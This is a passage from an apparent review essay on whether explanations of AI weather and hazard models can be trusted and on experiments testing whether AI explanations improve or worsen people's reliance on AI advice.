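Researchers who explain a working weather or hazard model have no known correct explanation to compare theirs with, so they usually check it against known physics and treat a match as a sign that the model works for the right reasons. CW3E (2025), a weather research centre in California, made this argument when it announced its study of cyclone Xynthia. It called the question of whether AI models learn atmospheric physics crucial to "increasing our trust in their estimates", and said that people could then use the models with confidence to predict extreme weather.

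*Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (Farajpoor and Narimani, 2026) reviews 137 studies that applied AI to floods, wildfires, droughts and other hazards. Of these, 27 (19.7%) used an explainability method. Farajpoor and Narimani warn that a plausible saliency map does not show that the explanation is faithful. Many of the studies map a flood or a burned area after the event, and the count excludes global weather models, so the share among forecasting models could be quite different.

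An explanation that matches known physics is a reason to trust the model only if three assumptions hold. The explanation must describe what the model computes, and it must match physics better than a flawed model's explanation would. The model must also keep following physics in weather unlike its training data.

### A cyclone compared with a physics-based model

In 2014, Doyle and colleagues traced the winds of the storm Xynthia back to the initial weather with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model. Their work gave Baño-Medina and colleagues an unusually good reference when they did the same by backpropagation through SFNO, a neural network with 73 input variables. SFNO forecast the storm well, with an error for wind energy over the Bay of Biscay of 58 m²/s², compared with 82 for the ECMWF's physics-based model.

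The two sets of sensitivity maps looked very similar. Both had the strongest moisture sensitivity along a filament of moist air west of the Azores and an S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind off Portugal. For longer forecasts, the network's sensitive areas lay further west, as expected when the wind carries weather eastwards. Baño-Medina and colleagues concluded that the network had learned physically meaningful links.

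The researchers call the comparison "purely qualitative". The two models started from different data and used different grids and measures of humidity, so the researchers compared the maps by eye and gave no score for the match. Without a score, it is hard to tell whether a worse network would have matched less well.

The evidence that the gradients describe the network is stronger. Baño-Medina and colleagues changed the initial weather along the gradients and ran the network again. The changes were no more than about 1 metre per second for wind and 1 °C for temperature. Wind energy in the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s², and the opposite changes lowered it by about as much. When they moved the same changes 20 degrees west, the forecast hardly changed.

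They also found that the forecast winds were sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and they knew of no physical reason for this. The network depended so heavily on geopotential that this partly masked the effects of the other variables, and the same happened with two typhoons. Surface pressure responded less than in the physics-based model, which may mean that the network links its variables too loosely. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* found similar evidence in forecasts of storms that hit the UK in February 2020. The errors of physically linked variables were less strongly correlated in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather than in the physics-based model.

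Xynthia made up a tiny part of SFNO's training data. Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that this is not a problem, because coherent links would be evidence of generalisation and an unphysical pattern would suggest overfitting. They found both coherent links and an unphysical pattern, but mention only the coherent links in their abstract.

### What an expert can see

An explanation can be faithful or not, and plausible or not, which makes four cases.

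| Explanation | What an expert sees | What it means for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | A map that makes sense | The model responds to sensible inputs, at least in this case |
| Unfaithful but plausible | A map that makes sense | Unknown, and the model may rely on something else |
| Faithful but implausible | A strange map | The model has a fault, or has found something experts don't know |
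| Unfaithful and implausible | A strange map | Unknown, because the explanation method has failed |

An expert who looks at the map can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful. If the map looks strange, the expert knows that either the model or the method needs checking, but an unfaithful map can also look sensible, and then the expert has no such warning.

An explanation's agreement with physics is still some evidence that the model is sound. Suppose half of all models are sound, and experts find the explanation plausible for 90% of sound models and 60% of flawed ones. A plausible explanation then raises the chance that the model is sound from 50% to 60%, while an implausible one lowers it to 20%. The strength of this evidence depends on how often flawed models produce plausible explanations, which a study of one model cannot measure.

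Experts can also miss faults in the forecast itself. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes simulated hurricanes that looked convincing but broke gradient wind balance, a basic relation between wind and pressure in mature cyclones. The errors were largest near the storms' centres.

### Four accurate networks

Chen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts physical behaviour. They trained four networks on the same simulations of a fluid heated from below. All four forecast the fluid's behaviour well, with average errors below about 12% over 100 steps. The researchers then compared each network's gradients with the adjoint of the simulation itself, which avoids the mismatches in the Xynthia study.

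| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Similarity to the correct pattern (1 is perfect) | Relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

Three of the four networks had sensitivities that were less accurate than a map of all zeros, which would have a relative error of exactly 1. The Swin Transformer made the second most accurate forecasts, but its sensitivities were no better than those of the network with the least accurate forecasts.

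When Chen and colleagues changed the initial state and ran each network again, the response closely matched what the network's gradient predicted. The gradients were therefore faithful, and they revealed a real fault in the networks that was not visible in the forecast scores. The fault matters in practice because the networks also misjudged how uncertainty in the starting conditions would spread. Forecasters who used such a network to run many slightly different forecasts would get a misleading range of outcomes.

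An expert would probably have questioned the Swin Transformer's map, which broke one long band into patches of mixed sign. AFNO's map was very noisy and somewhat displaced, but it highlighted roughly the right region, and an expert who didn't have the adjoint map for comparison might have accepted it.

Chen and colleagues also examined a network that forecasts El Niño up to 20 months ahead, for which they had no adjoint. They found that its sensitivities were similar across events, predicted the network's own response to changed inputs and matched known precursors of El Niño. But the faulty fluid networks had also responded as their gradients predicted, so the second finding is not evidence that this network has learned the physics of El Niño. That evidence comes largely from the match with known precursors.

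A model can have correct sensitivities for familiar weather and still forecast unfamiliar weather poorly. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a version of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on data without any strong tropical cyclones. The network failed to forecast a strong cyclone, although it could have learned the relevant physics from weaker ones.

### Two methods that agree

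When there is no reference to check an explanation against, researchers can compare two explanation methods. Koprolin and colleagues did this for Aurora's forecast of humidity about 1,500 metres above sea level around Zurich, starting from the weather on 15 July 2024. Integrated gradients gave positive scores to temperature south-east of the city and negative scores to a region near Lyon. RISE, which hides random areas, highlighted similar regions. They take this agreement as a sign that the pattern does not come merely from the path that integrated gradients follows.

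However, the two methods are not fully independent. Both use the same blurred weather map as a baseline, so a poor baseline could cause the same errors in both.

For a longer forecast, the attribution moved upwind to western France and northern Spain, and wind maps showed air flowing from there towards Zurich. Koprolin and colleagues call the pattern plausible, but caution that visual agreement alone does not establish a physical mechanism. Any model that carries air with the wind should produce a similar pattern, even if it handles humidity badly.

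They also scrambled Aurora's learned numbers, as in the sanity checks described earlier, using five random versions for each of three forecasts. The maps from all four methods in the software lost nearly all their structure, so the methods passed this minimum test. The team plans to evaluate the software with weather or climate scientists.

### Counting expected effects

In *Assessing and explaining temporal deep learning models for wildfire danger prediction*, Becker, Natel and Nowack (2026) made the comparison with known science more systematic. They trained seven deep-learning models and two tree-based ones, random forest and XGBoost, to predict whether a fire of more than 30 hectares would start the next day at a given place in the Mediterranean region. Each model received 24 variables for that place over the previous 30 days, including temperature, humidity, soil moisture and distance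 from roads.

All seven deep-learning models beat the tree-based ones on the F1 score, which combines the share of fires a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best, a transformer, scored 0.81, compared with 0.79 for XGBoost and 0.75 for random forest. The advantage was statistically clear over random forest but less consistent over XGBoost.

The researchers then listed the effects that fire science predicts for 19 of the variables, such as heat raising the danger and moist soil lowering it. They calculated SHAP scores for the test cases and checked whether high and low values of each variable pushed the prediction in the expected direction. Random forest matched fire science on 13 of the 19 effects and XGBoost on 12. The deep-learning models were more accurate, but none matched on more than 11.

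A gap of one or two effects is small, and the models' physics may not be the cause. Becker and colleagues scored the tree-based models with an efficient method designed for trees, but estimated the deep-learning models' scores from 1,000 sampled combinations of 720 inputs. Several temperature variables are also correlated, so SHAP can shift credit from one to another.

The list of expected effects could be wrong too. No model showed the expected link between stronger wind and more fires. Becker and colleagues suggest that wind may affect how far a fire spreads more than whether it starts, and that the models may not separate hot, windy days from wet, windy ones.

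Surface temperature, humidity, air temperature and rain had the highest SHAP scores across the models. Becker and colleagues warn against confirmation bias because this ranking looks right. People start most wildfires, yet population and distance from roads had little influence on the predictions, which the researchers attribute to coarse data on human activity. An expert who saw heat and dryness at the top of the ranking might not notice how little the main source of ignition affected the predictions.

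The choice of cases can also make explanations look better than they are. In *From Black Box to Insight*, Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to wildfire models trained on the same Mediterranean dataset, but explained only correctly predicted fires, to keep the results consistent and reliable. They present the explanations as support for emergency planners, but explanations of correctly predicted fires alone cannot show planners what a miss or a false alarm looks like.

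### One El Niño, three explanations

Hui and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 10,000 years of simulated Pacific climate. Each network's forecasts, made ten months ahead, accounted for more than 95% of the variation in eastern Pacific sea surface temperature. The researchers then explained the forecasts of the strongest El Niño in the test data, which reached 4.45 °C above normal.

Their method uses the average gradient outer product, a table M that summarises the network's gradients over all n training examples:

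M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(zⱼ) ∇f(zⱼ)ᵀ.

This table records which combinations of inputs generally change the forecast most. The explanation for an input x is the direction of

M^½ (x − μ),

where μ is the average state. Multiplying by M^½ emphasises the parts of the current anomaly that lie along those influential combinations. For the earlier example f = x₁ − x₂, the result points the same way as the gradient.

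The explanation for the convolutional network was a smooth pattern, with an unusually deep layer of warm water along the equator and a shallow one in the south-eastern Pacific. The equatorial part fits the standard theory that warm water builds up there before an El Niño. The explanation for a fully connected network was more irregular, and the one for a transformer contained block-shaped artefacts with no obvious physical meaning. On a smoothness scale with a maximum of 1, the three explanations scored 0.80, 0.67 and 0.34, respectively.

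Hui and colleagues based their physical interpretation on the convolutional network. This choice is reasonable for finding hypotheses about El Niño, but it weakens the argument that agreement with physics validates a model. If several networks are about equally accurate and researchers interpret the one with the smoothest map, a match with theory is less surprising. Smoothness is also a better sign of plausibility than of faithfulness, since a network can depend on a ragged pattern.

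They went beyond visual comparison by nudging the simulated ocean along the pattern. Nine of the ten attempts to produce an El Niño ended between 4.33 and 4.59 °C, close to the original event, and the tenth reached 3.16 °C. The La Niñas they produced were weaker than the original, at −1.46 to −1.86 °C compared with −2.14 °C.

The researchers also tried the average state of the ocean before the strongest past events, a pattern that needs no neural network. For El Niño, this pattern produced less warming than the network's explanation did. For La Niña, the two produced similar cooling, so the explanation added little to the simple average.

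### Looking for storm types inside a network

The methods so far explain a forecast in terms of its inputs. In *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead looked inside a network that predicts rain over South Korea for concepts that forecasters use, such as typhoons and weather fronts. The network takes in seven radar images from the past hour, along with the hourly average, the location and the date. For each point on the map, it predicts one of eight categories of rain intensity, one to six hours ahead.

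Kim and colleagues used forecasters' reports to label past rain events with 63 "concepts", including typhoon, stationary front and isolated thunderstorm. They divided each radar scene into separate areas of rain and recorded the activity in the network's deepest layer for each area. They then trained a linear classifier for each concept to recognise it from that activity. The classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.77. The software also shows the three past cases with the most similar activity and their most likely concepts, so a forecaster can compare them with today's rain.

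Each classifier also defines a direction v in the network's activity along which its concept becomes stronger. The effect on a rain category is

S = ∇Ψ · v,

where Ψ is the network's total score for that category across the map, and the gradient is taken with respect to the activity. A concept's importance is the share of cases in which S is positive. Typhoons, fronts and isolated thunderstorms were important for rain above 30 millimetres an hour, as a forecaster would expect.

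An accurate classifier shows that the network's activity contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information. A typhoon and a scattered shower look so different on radar that even an untrained network's activity might separate them. The importance score tests whether the network uses the concept, but it ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the output very slightly in every case gets the maximum score.

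Kim and colleagues also used the classifiers to look for faults. A bright band is a radar error that occurs when melting snow reflects the beam so strongly that it looks like heavy rain. The classifiers labelled bright bands as convection with almost 100% probability, and five versions trained on different parts of the data barely disagreed. Kim and colleagues suggest treating such certainty as a possible sign of overestimated rain. But convection should also produce a confident label, so a forecaster could not use that confidence to tell convection from a bright band.

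The classifiers were much less certain about drizzle and other light rain. Kim and colleagues think the network represents light rain poorly and tends to overestimate it. The importance scores also suggested a bias towards heavy rain, which the researchers attribute to a training objective that prioritised heavy rain. An engineer could respond by changing the objective. However, the researchers took their examples from reports that had already identified the bright bands and light rain, so the test does not show that the method would find an unknown fault.

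### A missed fire and its explanation

In one case study, explaining a failed hazard prediction led to a change in the model. On 15 June 2022, a large fire started in the Spanish province of Zamora. Becker and colleagues' transformer had given it a probability of 0.19, below the alarm threshold of 0.5. On 17 July, the same model correctly predicted a fire of similar size 23 kilometres away.

The SHAP scores made sense, with moist soil lowering the probability in June and heat and dry air raising it in July. A heatwave had preceded the July fire, but lightning reportedly started the June one. On this account, the model assessed the weather correctly but could not have predicted the June ignition because it had no data on lightning.

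A further experiment cast doubt on that account. Daytime land surface temperature had the highest average SHAP score across all the models, so Becker and colleagues retrained the transformer without it. The probability of the June fire rose from 0.19 to 0.52, just enough for an alarm. The original model's use of surface temperature may therefore have suppressed a correct warning. Satellites often cannot measure surface temperature through cloud, and Vu and colleagues found that 31% of its values were missing from the dataset. Researchers fill such gaps with averages.

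This fault is plausible, but one fire is weak evidence for it. Retraining changes the whole network, and with a different random start the probability might have stayed below 0.5. A better test would retrain both versions several times and compare their misses and false alarms over many fires. Becker and colleagues also call for a broader analysis.

For the June fire, the SHAP scores added up to a negative number and the integrated-gradients scores to a positive one. Both can be right, because the two explanation methods used different baselines. SHAP compared the fire's prediction with the model's average prediction, while integrated gradients compared it with the prediction for an input of all zeros.

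Becker and colleagues found and partly fixed a bigger weakness without using any attribution method. An ordinary accuracy check showed that the transformer's F1 score was 0.84 within 100 kilometres of the coast but only 0.62 further inland, where both Zamora fires burned. Just 27% of the fires in the dataset were inland. Training a separate inland model raised the score there to 0.73.

Explanations can also point to faults in the data. Higgs and colleagues describe work by Vonich and Hakim, who used gradients through GraphCast to find systematic corrections to the starting conditions in ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. The corrections reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86%. Higgs and colleagues see the method as a way to expose biases in ERA5. The large reduction shows that the gradients describe GraphCast well, but the corrections might partly compensate for GraphCast's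 own errors. The evidence of a fault in ERA5 would be stronger if the corrections also improved forecasts from an unrelated model.

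## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

An explanation can be consistent with physics without helping the person who reads it. Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by randomly assigning people to receive the same AI advice either alone or with an explanation. They know which advice is wrong, so they can compare how often each group accepts right and wrong advice. The fairest test uses explanations that truthfully describe or support the AI's answer, rather than placebo or misleading ones. These experiments have mostly used everyday tasks, and most participants have been crowdworkers, people who do short online jobs for pay.

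### Showing people the model's formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 crowdworkers estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two or eight features, but both versions almost always made the same predictions. Unlike a saliency map, the formula is certain to be a faithful explanation because it is the model.

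In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because its predictions were more accurate than the participants' final estimates.

All participants then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the formula predicted an unreasonably high price. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

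The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they learned about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, and that people who could work out the model's answer had anchored on it. In the fourth experiment, they removed the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction, and warned half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model's mistake when they had no warning, but made no clear difference when they had one.

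These results come from one or two extreme apartments per experiment, so they may not apply to more ordinary errors. They do show that a faithful explanation can make a mistake harder to notice.

### When the AI is no better than the person

Many earlier studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI will improve their accuracy, as in the invented example of 100 warnings.

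*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Crowdworkers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer, similar to a saliency map. For logic questions, it was a short written argument. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

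People with AI help did better than people alone or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not add to the improvement. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, people who saw the AI's confidence 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words 88%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong, as we would expect if the explanations were persuading them. On the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, and that participants, who saw the correct answer after each decision, learned to discount its advice. The AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set, so a few unusual reviews could produce such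 differences.

The researchers also showed people the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI only helps people who can then find the right answer. In a sample of written comments, 42% of participants mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

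Participants still rated some explanations highly. On the beer reviews, one group saw explanations written by a person, which included the opposing case when the AI's confidence was low. In that group, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

The human-AI teams in Bansal and colleagues' study did unusually well compared with those in other studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people with AI help did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger and continually updated successor, reports the same. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination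 fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the two. Results varied widely between experiments. These averages measure the effect of AI help as a whole, not of explanations, but they show how much performance people lose by following the AI at the wrong times, a loss that a good explanation would reduce.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Delaying advice is one way to make people think about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 crowdworkers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested a swap and was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each possible replacement.

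Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, automatic judgements. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

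| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall scores were almost the same as when people saw the advice immediately, so the forcing designs must have lowered scores when the AI was right. Since three quarters of the advice was right, the averages imply that people chose correctly on roughly 67% of those questions with the forcing designs and 72% when they saw the advice immediately. Choosing between the designs, like choosing a warning threshold, therefore depends on the relative harm of two errors, in this case following wrong advice and rejecting right advice.

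The three forcing designs did not differ measurably from one another. Participants who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which suggests that user ratings are a poor guide to which design works best. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than they helped other people on the complete task, which also required choosing the replacement.

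Everyone who received advice could also see an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. It does show how easily people overlook explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, its list of recognised ingredients left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed, but few did.

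### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. A person can accept the advice unchecked, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check it. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

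The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that the AI is right, q the chance of a right answer after checking, B the value of a right answer, and c the cost of the effort. Checking is worthwhile if

(q − p) · B > c.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and checking catches every mistake. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents on average. If it earns one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother. An explanation can help by lowering c or raising q. The inequality also implies that people will check a better AI less. If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking for the 50-cent reward is worth only 2.5 cents, so a larger share of its mistakes may go unnoticed.

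Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 crowdworkers, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually 80% accurate, suggested an exit. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the explanation made no difference to over-reliance, as the researchers had predicted. They expected it to help in 25-by-25 mazes but found no clear effect. In 50-by-50 mazes, which take a lot of effort to solve, people who saw the path accepted wrong advice less often. They also made more correct decisions overall, so the explanation did not simply make them reject all advice. A later study found the same reduction in over-reliance with new participants.

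People who read the path in words ("left, up, right") accepted wrong advice about as often as people who had no explanation, and more often than people who saw the path drawn on the maze. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted the wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the payment for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, people gave up more of their possible earnings for explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

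### How well the account fits the earlier results

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why earlier experiments found no benefit. Judging a review is easy, so highlighted words save little effort. Checking a written argument about a logic question can take as much work as answering the question, and checking an AI's estimates for a meal's ingredients takes about as much effort as estimating the meal's carbohydrates directly. Forcing designs instead make it harder to accept advice without thinking.

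This explains why explanations sometimes make no difference, but not why they sometimes do harm. If people ignored explanations that were too much trouble to use, they would do no worse than without them. But on two tasks in Bansal and colleagues' study, participants made more mistakes when the AI's wrong answer came with an explanation. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, or they may find its argument convincing.

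In the apartment experiments, people who saw the formula had everything they needed to catch the mistake, since it showed that three bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment. But they did worse than people who had no formula, and a short warning removed the difference. Distraction explains this better than the idea that people decided checking wasn't worth the effort.

The account is also hard to test against past experiments because nobody measured how much effort checking took, so one can call a task too easy or an explanation too difficult after seeing the result. The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers registered most of their predictions in advance and most came true. They show that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking is otherwise hard and the explanation makes mistakes easy to see.

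### Explanations only when trust is low

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether explanations work better at some moments than at others. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases. For each case, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

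The trust ratings predicted what the doctors did next. When doctors disagreed with the AI and their trust was high, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an experiment with explanations that users could explore in conversation, also found that higher trust and a better understanding of the AI could partly explain an increase in reliance on wrong advice.

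Srinivasan and Thomason showed some participants a short argument for the AI's answer only when their trust in the AI was below 5. At those moments, these participants rejected 13–31% fewer right answers than people who never saw explanations, and their accuracy was 10–19% higher. Over-reliance did not rise enough to cancel the benefit. Showing the argument every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate overall. When trust was above 8, the researchers gave reasons why the AI might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10–23%.

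These results suggest that explanations can correct a bias in either direction if the system detects which way the user is leaning. But a tool that gives reasons supporting its answer whenever trust is low still pushes people towards agreement. That helps people who have been too sceptical, but would harm those who had good reason to doubt the answer.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. People who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding and the others didn't, so the pause could have caused some of the improvement. In a separate test, a ten-second pause reduced errors when trust was high. The researchers also compared people at moments of low trust, and the explanations could have affected who reached those moments. With only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each group, a few people with persistently low trust could have strongly affected the result.

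The method would also be hard to use in practice. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate people's trust from their behaviour, without asking them, but could not do it accurately enough.

### Evidence beside the explanation

People can examine the evidence behind an AI's answer as well as an explanation of how the AI reached it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to check factual claims with an AI's help. Each person saw eight claims, and the AI's verdict was wrong for half of them. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

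| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

The differences between the groups could have been due to chance. People could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, but explanations did not measurably help, even though people rated them as helpful.

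The explanations did change how people worked. Of the people given no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those given one. Some people evidently relied on the explanation instead of the evidence. This didn't measurably harm their decisions, but it could if an explanation left out something important. Warren and colleagues think that access to the documents made up for the lack of an explanation. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every group had access to the documents.

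Experienced people can also judge an explanation by the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players in a tournament. Teams gave their own answer to each bonus question, then saw answers and explanations from two AI systems and agreed on a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 43% to 82%, and they abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. The question writers had deliberately included questions that were hard for either people or AI, so the two had more room than usual to help each other.

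Sound reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that an AI's answer was right. The players' choices depended more on surface features, such as quotations and words that matched the question. Specific evidence from the question was one of the few features that predicted both correct answers and the players' choices. Nobody assigned explanations at random, so these are only associations, but they suggest that experts, too, may favour explanations that look right.

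### What might carry over to a heat map

A forecaster's task differs from all of these in how easily an explanation can expose a mistake.

| Task | Participants | Wrong advice | How a person could spot a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices | Crowdworkers | A few extreme cases | Notice that the formula overvalues extra bathrooms |
| Reviews and logic questions | Crowdworkers | 16% and 35% | Compare the highlights or argument with the full text |
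| Meals | Crowdworkers | 25% | Notice an ingredient missing from the list |
| Mazes | Crowdworkers | Usually 20% | See the path go through a wall |
| Science questions and diagnoses | Laypeople and doctors | 29–36% | Judge the argument from their own knowledge |
| Fact-checking | Crowdworkers | 50% | Read the source documents |

The maze result is the best evidence that explanations can help, but it is the least likely to apply to a heat map. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, but a heat map over a hook echo doesn't prove that a tornado forecast is right, because some storms with hook echoes produce no tornado and the map may not show what the model relied on. Discussing their own results, Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly note that highlighted image patches give incomplete information about a model, and that SHAP scores do not necessarily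 tell users whether a prediction is right.

A heat map can still expose some mistakes. If its brightest patch lies on a known radar error, such as a bright band of melting snow, a forecaster can quickly recognise the error and discount the forecast. The cost-benefit account predicts that a faithful heat map would help in such cases. Its overall benefit depends on how common they are. If radar errors caused 5 of 20 wrong warnings, a heat map could expose those 5, but the maps for the other 15 might look reasonable.

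Time pressure makes checking harder to justify, because attention to one storm takes time from the others. None of these experiments varied time pressure, but the account implies that forecasters would accept more advice unchecked on a busy night. High stakes should have the opposite effect by making a correct decision more valuable. Payments of a few cents are too small to show which effect would be stronger.

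Forced waiting would also be difficult. With six storms, a 30-second wait for each would take three minutes, but a new radar scan arrives every two. Forecasters could more realistically record their own judgement before seeing the model's probability, perhaps only for the first warning on each storm. The apartment and meal experiments both give this some support. A short notice that a storm is unlike those in the training data would take even less time, and in the apartment experiments a similar notice worked better than showing people the formula.

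It seems unwise to assume that training protects forecasters from accepting wrong AI advice. They know far more about storms than crowdworkers know about apartment prices, so they may notice an odd case without a warning. But doctors also accepted more wrong advice when they trusted the AI, and explanations for every diagnosis made them less accurate.

Forecasters also get less feedback than participants in some of these experiments. Bansal and colleagues' participants and Srinivasan and Thomason's saw the right answer after each decision, so they could learn when to distrust the AI. The trivia players also became much better over the tournament at choosing between two conflicting AI answers. A forecaster may wait hours for damage reports, and a storm over empty country may produce none. Even a complete report is little evidence of whether a single probability was accurate, so a forecaster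 would need many storms to learn whether the heat maps were worth following.

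## Experiments with empty, wrong or unhelpful explanations

A truthful explanation can change someone's decision because it contains useful information or because it makes the advice look better supported. To separate these effects, researchers can give some people an empty explanation, which contains nothing useful. Suppose people accept 60% of an AI's advice without an explanation, 75% with a real one and 75% with an empty one. In that case, the content of the real explanation added nothing to acceptance. If the empty explanation had raised acceptance only to 65%, the content would account for the other 10 percentage points.

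Experiments with empty explanations test persuasion most directly, because an empty explanation can't help anyone tell right advice from wrong. Other experiments give people a truthful explanation of a faulty model. That explanation contains evidence of the fault, so these experiments test whether people notice it.

### Placebo explanations

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took the idea of placebic explanations from an experiment at a library copying machine. Langer and colleagues asked people to let someone else copy five pages first. Without a reason, 60% agreed. When the person claimed to be in a rush, 94% agreed, and 93% did when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information.

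Eiband and colleagues tested the same effect with a mock diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, and a second saw placebo explanations, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third read how the app used those details to calculate calories, and how certain each recommendation was.

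| Of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The placebo worked about as well as the real explanation. However, six people in the real group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebo group. The meal choices are weak evidence because the groups were small. If explanations had no effect, a split as uneven as 0 and 4 would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

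The placebo was also not quite empty, because it promised the best result to anyone who followed the recommendation. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the presence of a reason did. Salad was not a wrong answer, so the study measured acceptance but not over-reliance.

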